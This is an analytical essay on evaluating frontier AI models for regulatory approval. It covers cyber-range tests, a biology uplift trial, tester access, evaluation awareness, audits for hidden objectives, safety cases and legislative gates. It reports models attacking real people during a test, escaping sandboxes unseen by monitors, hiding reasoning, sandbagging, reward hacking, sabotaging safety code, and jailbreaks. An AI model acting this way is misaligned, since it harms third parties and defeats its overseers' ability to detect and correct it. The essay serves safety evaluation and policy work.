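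The software that connects a model to its tools also affects the result. Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, runs several such programs and reports the success rate of the best one, according to its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. That is the right choice for a safety test, since a serious attacker would also pick the best one. Forecasts have the same problem, so *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives separate predictions for weak and strong elicitation.

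The right human comparison depends on the threat. If the concern is that a model could replace a skilled hacker, testers need to know how experts perform. If the concern is that it could turn an amateur into a capable attacker, testers should compare amateurs using the model with amateurs who have only the internet.

### Three successes in ten attempts

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, on The Last Ones, a *cyber range*, or simulated computer network built to be attacked. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and was the first model to finish it. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

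If a model succeeds in three of ten runs, the exact 95% interval for its success rate is about 7% to 65%. At a true rate of 7%, it would succeed in three or more of ten runs only about one time in 40, and at 65% it would succeed in three or fewer about as rarely.

One genuine success is enough to show a regulator that the model can carry out this attack without human help. How reliably it can do so remains very uncertain. To have a 90% chance of at least one success, an attacker would need about three attempts at a 65% success rate but about 32 at 7%, assuming independent attempts. On the range, extra attempts only used more tokens, because nobody was defending the network and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, the first failure might alert the defenders, so reliability would matter much more. Measuring a success rate near 30% to within ten percentage points would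 take about 80 runs.

Someone also has to check that a success is genuine. In a test of hacking ability, a model may find a shortcut to the answer without carrying out the attack. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of this ability.

Ten failures would have been less conclusive than one success was, because they would still be compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, and because a model that recognises a test might fail on purpose. Mythos Preview initially failed to complete Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at such attacks, since the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. A newer *checkpoint*, a version saved at another point in the model's development, later completed Cooling Tower in 3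 of 10 runs.

That checkpoint also completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. The difference between six successes and three could easily be luck, though the first success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. Early reports on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 differ by a single run. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives 2 of 10 on The Last Ones, while AISI later gave 3 of 10.

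### A harder network, solved at the first attempt

The Last Ones had weak defences and a route that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately left open. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, the network of a fictional research company, with stronger defences and no such route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 1, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run.

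| Model | Range | Runs solved | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

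An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. The newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to solve the range, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

These results leave little doubt about the models' reliability on this network. However, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no passwords. The results are therefore strong evidence of what the models can do once inside a network and weaker evidence that they could break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately. Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks, and it had automatic defences but no security staff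 watching for intruders.

The fastest run passed the test in 5 hours and 18 minutes. Some news reports compared that with the five months AISI spent building the test, but this comparison doesn't show how long a human attacker would take.

### Novices in a laboratory

A cyberattack test can run entirely on a computer, but making a biological weapon also takes laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial so far of whether models help beginners with that work.

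In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a lab in Massachusetts. Each worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

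Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62).

This doesn't show that the models were harmless. The interval runs from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the tasks proved far harder. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. If a regulator had set the threshold at a doubling, the trial could not have shown that the models were below it.

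People with models made more partial progress. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with models than without got that far. When growing human cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

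Elicitation was probably weak. The participants had four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture of their work for advice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not have helped. The models also often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments and chemicals to use.

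Tests on a computer have produced very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also outperformed experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which again suggests that people weren't getting the most out of them.

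The two studies are compatible because knowing a procedure is different from physically carrying it out. The trial by Hong and colleagues is more relevant to a regulator worried about amateurs in a laboratory, but the models it used are now more than a year old. It also tested separate tasks, provided the materials, and did not include trained biologists. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

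### What government testers can see

AISI tests models before release under voluntary arrangements with developers. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. The two jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which was less capable at hacking than the leading American models.

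Testing now covers how models tend to behave as well as what they can do. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the AI Security Institute checked whether the model would attack outside targets without permission during a hacking test. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that another AI model simulated the whole environment, so the attacks could not reach anyone.

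During one of AISI's routine hacking tests in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI has since tightened the security of its test environment. A regulator that requires tests with a model's safeguards off should also require that they be run in a secure environment.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what a tester receives into access to the model, information about it, and time. With *black-box* access, the tester can only send requests and read the answers, though the developer may switch off the safeguards. *Grey-box* access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. *White-box* access lets the tester examine all of the model's workings and train it further.

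Testers with more access to a model are less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but greater access also gives more people the means to steal the model or leak its design. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching access to the size of the change. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access for a step change or a release that depends on the test results. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access but does not define the term. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, testers need to be able to train it further, because its users will be able to.

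Testers can more easily find what the developer overlooked if they know what data the model was trained on and which tests the developer has already run. They can then check whether test questions leaked into the training data and focus on what the developer hasn't tested.

Testers often have little time with a model. AISI and another tester, Apollo Research, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, 2026, and OpenAI published its safety report on the model four days later. At GPT-6 Astra's median pace, a tester could complete only two consecutive Zero Energy runs in four days. AISI can run copies in parallel, but four days still leaves little time to correct a setup error and start again.

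### Later tools, outgrown tests and safeguards

Even a well-run test can go out of date. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes hacking challenges that novices found very difficult with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. People with no expertise can now solve all of them in less than an hour if they can install Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models write and run programs. The models also improved, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tool. But it shows that a user's failure with a chatbot can reveal little about what the same user could do a year later. An approval granted because testers failed at a dangerous task should therefore state which tools they used and lapse when much better ones appear.

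Models also become too capable for existing tests to measure fully. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. It also solved the six longest tasks in AISI's set on every attempt, though each would take an expert at least eight hours and AISI had limited the tokens it could use. Such a result shows that a model has reached the level of the test, but not how far it exceeds that level. AISI had expected Zero Energy to last much longer than it did. A rule should therefore define the harmful task and let testers replace the test.

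Harder tests exist. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real computer systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

A model tested with its safeguards off differs from the product the public gets. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with protections against hacking requests and lets only approved security specialists use a more permissive version. The Zero Energy result is therefore a fair guide to what someone who stole the model could do with it, but not to what an ordinary customer could do.

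Testers have to examine a model's safeguards separately from its abilities. AISI's staff took six hours to develop a *jailbreak* for GPT-5.5, a way of getting the model to answer requests it should refuse. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had chosen for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. AISI had measured the model's abilities but could not say how well the released product was protected.

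Safeguards on one company's model also become less useful as other developers catch up. The AI Security Institute found that recent models with published weights matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautions that this gap may not hold for the more recent jumps in ability. If the gap does hold, a regulator who approves a dangerous model because of its safeguards has about half a year before anyone can download a similar model without those safeguards.

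## Judging whether a model is misaligned

A hacking test has a clear result, because a model doesn't complete a 32-step attack by accident. A test for misalignment has to detect a tendency that may appear only in some situations, and the model may be able to recognize that it is being tested. Drug regulators don't have this problem, because a tablet contains the same amount of codeine whether or not a chemist is measuring it.

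Evidence about the process is no stronger, because no known training method guarantees what a model will aim for. Training rewards what a model does, and the same action can come from different motives. One model might report its mistakes because its developer wants honesty, while another might do so because it has learned that the *grader*, the person or program that scores its work, rewards such reports. Both get the same scores until the grader starts rewarding something else. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that "alignment is not solved" and that developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

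Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) applies the word "misaligned" to computations inside a model. According to the definition quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's written principles. By that definition, a model can be misaligned even if every answer it has given looks fine. A regulator therefore has to infer misalignment from the model's behaviour, its training and whatever researchers can read of its internal workings.

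### A better sandbox score from a more suspicious model

Anthropic tests whether its models stay inside a sandbox that it has deliberately weakened. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. If we take these figures at face value, the newer model breaks the rules about a twelfth as often.

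But in 96% of runs in one AISI check, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the institute's checks on new models before release.

Suppose the model had been equally suspicious in the sandbox test. If *r* is the overall rate of misbehaviour and *a* is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, the rate in the remaining runs could be as high as *r* / (1 − *a*). With *r* at 3.1% and *a* at 96%, that maximum is 78%, but the true rate could also be 3.1% or zero. A regulator wants to know how often the model would break out when it suspected nothing, and the sandbox score hardly limits that rate.

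Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test helps only a little. About 40 of a thousand scenarios would remain, and even if the model behaved perfectly in all 40, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 7%. The model may also have suspected a test in some of those 40 without saying so in writing.

AISI's 96% comes from a different test, and a model can consider a possibility without acting on it. Anthropic uses a stricter measure, in which investigators use tools that read a model's internal activity and an AI judge then scores each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings link awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026) on the forum LessWrong, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored that high, compared with 32 to 36% for three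 other recent models.

The two measures lead to opposite conclusions about why the sandbox score improved. If Mythos 5 suspected a test in 35% of its runs and always behaved well in those, it must have broken out in 60% of the others to reach 39% overall. A model with the same habits that suspected a test in 43% of runs would still break out in 34% of all runs, so better training would have to explain nearly all of the fall to 3.1%. If that model suspected a test in 96% of runs, it would break out in only 2.4%, so the score could have fallen without any improvement from training.

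Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often the model is aware of a test but says almost nothing about how much that awareness changes its behaviour, or in which direction. An assessor should ask for both. Researchers can estimate the effect by running the same scenario without the obvious signs of a test, or by suppressing the internal activity that represents "this is a test", and checking whether the model behaves differently.

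### When the model thinks real people are simulated

Models often behave better when they know they are being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that OpenAI's models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned an evaluation. An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows that awareness of a test can also make behaviour worse.

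Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as was its normal practice then, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. The 95% confidence interval for that rate, calculated by the exact method, is about 10 to 36%.

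Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the test in simulation to find out why. The model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case.

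Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model knew nobody could get hurt. They are right, because a model that can persuade itself that real people are simulated can do so outside a test as well. A pass should count for less the more the model suspected it was being tested. The 3.1% figure is a reasonable ground for preferring Mythos 5.2 to Mythos 5, but a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5.2 would leave a sandbox in ordinary use.

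Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in this setting, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or greater awareness of being evaluated. If the developer and the government's testers can't settle this with access to the models, a regulator can't settle it from the scores alone.

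### Reading a model's reasoning

Much of the evidence about models' motives comes from the reasoning they write before they act. This reasoning is useful evidence only if a model needs to write down its plans and does so candidly. Google's misapplied penalty showed that a training mistake can make the reasoning less candid, and AISI's results suggest that models are becoming both less candid and less dependent on writing down their plans.

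To measure the first condition, AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it unprompted.

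In another AISI experiment, the researchers told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Its undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every attempt that needed the most complicated steps.

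Reasoning can also contradict what a model tells its user. AISI gave models a work history that already included sabotage and looked at the cases in which they continued it. In 65% of these cases, the reasoning of Mythos Preview, an earlier model, discussed sabotage while the model presented its work as harmless. For two older Claude models the figure was 5 to 8%. AISI doesn't know what causes this discrepancy. It reflects badly on the model, but it also supports the method, since an assessor who could read the reasoning would have caught it.

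*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how such methods might change. By December 2026, AISI's testing indicated that many properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Evidence that an earlier model reasoned openly is therefore a weak basis for trusting the next model's reasoning.

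### Comparing versions from one training run

A developer can learn something about a model's motives by keeping copies of it from different stages of training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run that trained only for ability, with no safety training.

Normally, nobody can tell a model that serves its users from one that serves its grader, because users and graders favor the same behavior. To create a conflict, the researchers trained two copies of each version on different sets of made-up documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty, and the other set reversed the two. They then gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking a promise it had made to its supervisor.

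| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version kept its promise in 91% of trials when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. It would have earned an excellent score on an ordinary honesty test, where the model can usually guess that the tester wants honesty.

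The pattern also appeared, more weakly, in coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or developers. When the conflict in the documents was between two parties other than the grader, behaviour changed comparatively little during training. This suggests that the training run made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, not just more responsive to documents.

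The method has an advantage over ordinary tests because the model learns the belief in training and never sees it in the prompt, where it might recognise it as a trap. But Højmark and colleagues show examples in which a model still recognised the conflict as a test and gave the answer it thought the testers wanted. The results also come from one training run, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. These versions had not received safety training, which might have reduced the effect or only taught the model what safety graders reward.

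An assessor can run this comparison for a regulator only if the developer has kept the intermediate versions and will let someone train copies of them. Neither the finished model nor a written description of its training would have revealed the change. But the result falls well short of a validated process, because nobody knows how much of this kind of training is too much.

### Misbehaviour that spreads from narrow training

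Training a model on programming can change its behavior in other areas, so an assessor reading a developer's training plan cannot assume that the effects will be limited to the subject taught. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered coding requests with code that contained security flaws and did not warn the user. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, such as recommending that AI should rule over humans. On a selected set of these questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

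The researchers then changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code to teach a class about security. The assistant's code was the same, but the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. An inspector therefore could not have judged the training data from the code alone, because its effect depended on the intention the data implied. In another version, the researchers taught the model to write flawed code only when the request contained a particular phrase. The model then misbehaved broadly only when the phrase was present, so an assessor who didn't know the phrase would have found very little wrong.

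These researchers chose the bad examples deliberately, but a developer can produce a similar effect by accident if its model learns to cheat on tests during training. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), using programming tasks from the company's real training. They first made sure the model knew how to cheat on those tasks. Once it was cheating, it also began to misbehave in other ways, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, so a test made up only of conversations would not have revealed that it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

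Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the spread, presumably because cheating no longer meant defying anyone. Højmark and colleagues call this remedy partial. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted by an average of 86 percentage points towards the grader's supposed preference, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

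Process evidence is most useful for judging whether a model is misaligned. If a model often cheated on its training tasks, an assessor has reason to test it much more widely, including as an agent, even if its scores in conversation are perfect. The developer's log of reward hacking is therefore one of the first records to ask for. A log that shows no cheating is weaker evidence, because the developer may have failed to detect it.

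### Auditors who search for a planted objective

Auditors can't easily measure how well they find hidden motives in ordinary models, because nobody knows what motives those models have. Researchers get around this by training a model to have a hidden motive they chose. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed graders liked, even when users wouldn't want it. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where chocolate didn't belong, because its training had included documents describing graders as liking chocolate. It also learned not to reveal the objective when asked.

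Four teams, knowing only that something was wrong with the model, then had three days to find out what. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all identified the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed. The successful teams searched the training data, questioned the model in unusual ways and used tools that pick out concepts active inside it.

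Four teams are too few to separate access from skill. The task was also easier than a real audit in one important way, because the training data contained documents that spelled out the graders' preferences, and an auditor could find them by searching for the right words. There are no such documents to find when a motive emerges by itself from millions of scored attempts.

Later experiments give a less encouraging picture.

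| Experiment | Who searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues (2025) | Four human teams | Three teams with weights and data succeeded, and one without them failed |
| Bricken and colleagues (2025), *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* | AI agents, on the same model | 13% of single investigations succeeded, and 42% when another agent pooled many of them |
| AISI (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* | A human team, on models that might be hiding an ability | The team couldn't reliably tell the guilty models from the innocent ones |
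| Sheshadri and colleagues (2026), *AuditBench* | AI agents, on 56 models with planted behaviours | Agents did best with tools that only question the model |

AuditBench complicates the case for deep access, because tools that read a model's internals sometimes helped its agents, but the agents often failed to use them well. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents were also easier to catch than those that had learned it from examples, which supports the worry about Marks's experiment. In AISI's game, the most reliable method was to train the suspect models further, which brought out the hidden ability. Further training also improved some models that weren't hiding anything, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding an ability. An auditor can use this method only with permission to train copies of the model.

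Detection rates of this kind show how much a clean audit should reassure a regulator. Suppose the regulator initially puts the chance that a model has a dangerous hidden objective at 10%, and that audits never raise false alarms. A clean result lowers that chance only to about 6% if the audit catches 42% of such objectives, but to about 1% if it catches 90%. Anyone who submits an audit as evidence should therefore report how often the same auditors, with the same access, have found objectives that others planted in similar models.

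### How a safety case combines the evidence

Because no single kind of evidence is enough, developers now combine several kinds in a safety case. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 builds one on three main claims about what to expect based on earlier models and training, the results of the alignment tests, and whether the model could have undermined those tests. The company's August 2026 case has eight claims, which also cover the monitoring meant to limit damage if the model is misaligned. A simplified case looks like this.

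| Step in the argument | Evidence for it | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained this way have not been dangerously misaligned | Training records and experience with earlier models | The new model may differ in ways that matter |
| Tests of this model found no dangerous objective | Behaviour, internal readings and trial use by employees | The model may have recognised the tests |
| The model couldn't have hidden one from the tests | Tests of how well it can reason and act unseen | It may have done less than its best |
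| If it is misaligned anyway, monitoring will limit the harm | Logs, drills and past incidents | Monitoring fails if the third step is wrong |

The argument depends mostly on the third step. In the August report, this is Claim 1, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to get around the oversight the company relies on. If this claim is true, the absence of observed misbehaviour is evidence that little is occurring. According to the report, many of its other claims also fail if this one is false.

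Anthropic's method multiplies the chance of a kind of misalignment by the harm it would do and by the fraction of that harm that safeguards would not prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tests leave a 2% chance of a dangerous objective and monitoring would stop 90% of the harm. The remaining risk is 2% × 10%, or 0.2%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the model can evade oversight. If it can, the clean tests are much weaker evidence, so the chance of a dangerous objective might be 20%, and monitoring might stop only a fifth of the harm, which leaves a risk of 20% × 80%, or 16%. Weighting the two cases gives 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 16%, or about 1.8%. That is nine times the first estimate, and 90% of it comes from the case in which the model can evade oversight.

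When each model is judged by comparison with an earlier one, a fault that went unnoticed in the first can be passed down the chain. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, it rated the alignment risk "very low" partly because the model showed no new concerning properties and was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which had already received the same rating. The 510(k) process relies on the same reasoning, and a chain of 510(k) clearances can pass on faults in the same way.

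Anthropic's ratings of its own models' risk have gradually risen, which people relying on the argument would miss if nobody looked back at earlier ratings. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from that summer's models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) still judged the risk from Mythos Preview very low, but higher than for earlier models. By August 2026 the rating was "low". Mowshowitz, a blogger who reads these reports closely, explains that the claims added up to a very low risk, but Anthropic chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

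Outside reviewers have had uneven access. For Opus 4.6, METR saw an unredacted report and other materials. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though some parts needed more analysis. Reviewers had much less access for the later review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they worked only from the company's internal report, and that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it did neither. A reviewer who reads only the argument can find gaps in its logic but can't find a test that someone left out.

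### Can anyone approve a model on this evidence?

Anthropic holds that combined evidence can justify release. The best argument for this is that a misaligned model would have to avoid detection many times in a row. If monitoring has an independent 10% chance of catching each harmful action, a model that attempts 50 would go unnoticed only about 0.5% of the time. Developers can also search a great deal of material. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs that models had reached the internet during tests and training. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious.

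The chances of detecting each of the 50 attempts are not independent, because one blind spot can hide them all. In the same episode, Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a whole set that also had internet access and included one of the four incidents. That incident dated from January 2026, and the company found it in August. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic noticed none of the incidents until the break-in at Hugging Face prompted it to look, and asks whether the company would notice a model that was trying to avoid attention. For some harms, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside computer, one success might be enough.

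Others would accept only a limited or staged release. Only in real use would a model be wrong to treat its situation as a test, so a closely monitored trial with a few users yields evidence that laboratory tests can't. If something goes wrong, the developer can also withdraw the model more easily from a thousand customers than from a billion. Drug and device regulators do much the same when they restrict who may prescribe a new product and require further studies.

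This argument is sound, but developers usually start with the wrong stage. They let their own employees use a model first, which may be the most dangerous setting for misalignment because the model can then reach source code, safety research and the training of its successors. In its own case, Anthropic treats catastrophic harm as less likely from outside use than from internal use. Yet according to Mowshowitz, the company's most capable model last summer, known only as Model 2, was for internal use only. Keeping a model in-house is a precaution against a biological weapons hazard, but with misalignment it may expose the most sensitive systems first. Staged approval therefore has to begin before employees get access.

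The most pessimistic position is that no current evidence could justify approving a much more capable model. Its strongest argument is that present safety cases depend more on what models can't do than on what their goals are. A model that can't hide its plans or carry out a long operation unseen is fairly safe whatever its goals, and capability tests can support that claim. They couldn't support it for a much stronger model, and the behavioural and internal evidence isn't yet good enough to replace them. Anthropic lists among its report's limitations that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. The jump from six-minute to 40-minute problems is an example of how quickly one of them can change.

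A critic can object that this standard would forbid every future model without saying what would satisfy it, and that a ban in one country doesn't stop development elsewhere. The first objection is fair, but supporters can meet it by naming the evidence they want. They could reasonably ask for an audit with a high measured detection rate, tested on models that are at least as capable as the one under review and that learned planted objectives from examples. No published experiment has come close to providing this evidence yet.

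For current models, the case for limited release is stronger. Mythos 5.2 still refused most of the time when AISI told it to try to escape, and monitors caught nearly all of the most complicated attempts. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, tentatively accepts its "low" rating for the model, though *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also says that such ratings come down to "vibes". An official could approve a limited release with a fixed expiry date, and renew it only if fresh evidence shows that the model cannot evade its monitors. If a developer can no longer show that, clean behavioural tests are not an adequate substitute, and the pessimists are right about that model.

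## Writing the requirement into law

No US statute yet lets an official approve a frontier model for limited release, or refuse it. Anyone drafting one must decide whom the rule covers, what evidence it requires and when, who judges that evidence, and who can refuse approval. These choices constrain each other. A rule that applies before training can't require tests of the finished model, and an official with no right to see the evidence has little use for a power to refuse.

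### Which companies or models to cover

The usual trigger is the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), or individual arithmetic steps. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs at a computing cost of at least $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that such triggers quickly go out of date. They note that o1-mini, which outperformed a larger model in mathematics, would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill's scope.

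Counting the operations is also difficult. Suppose a training run uses 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, but crashes force the developer to repeat 15% of the work. The total is below the threshold if the repeated work doesn't count and just above it, at 1.035 × 10²⁶, if it does. The same problem arises with the computation used to generate artificial training data. Two states with the same threshold could therefore disagree about whether it covers a particular model. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would avoid the counting, but it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

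Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the law to companies. Their sample text covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Officials can track a company's spending more easily than the design of its models, and a high threshold exempts start-ups. The rule can also address dangers that aren't specific to any one model, such as a stolen training method, a saboteur on the staff or a safety committee that management quietly abolishes. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a sound product risky overnight.

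A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as one. A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. Such abilities may spread soon, since AISI found that published models were only months behind closed ones at hacking.

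A law that covers companies can still require tests of their models. Under one rule that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, a covered developer would regularly disclose any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the models it trains, stores or offers, along with the tests it ran to look for them. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to add substantial capability, whether it called the result a new model or an update. A drafter could keep the same trigger and also require outside tests, or even approval.

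Approval brings back the problem of defining a "new model", which disclosure avoids because a company can report on all its models. An official who grants a licence has to specify what it covers. The licence could identify the weights by their hash, list the tools, thinking time and safeguards that the testers examined, and state which changes need another review.

### Where to put the gates

The timing of a gate determines what anyone can examine there.

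| Gate | Evidence available | Harm that a refusal can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Training plan, forecasts of ability, security and containment | Theft or escape of a model the developer isn't ready to contain |
| Before internal use | The model itself and its training records | Sabotage or misuse inside the company |
| Before release | The model, its safeguards and its record in internal use | Misuse by customers and faults that reach the public |

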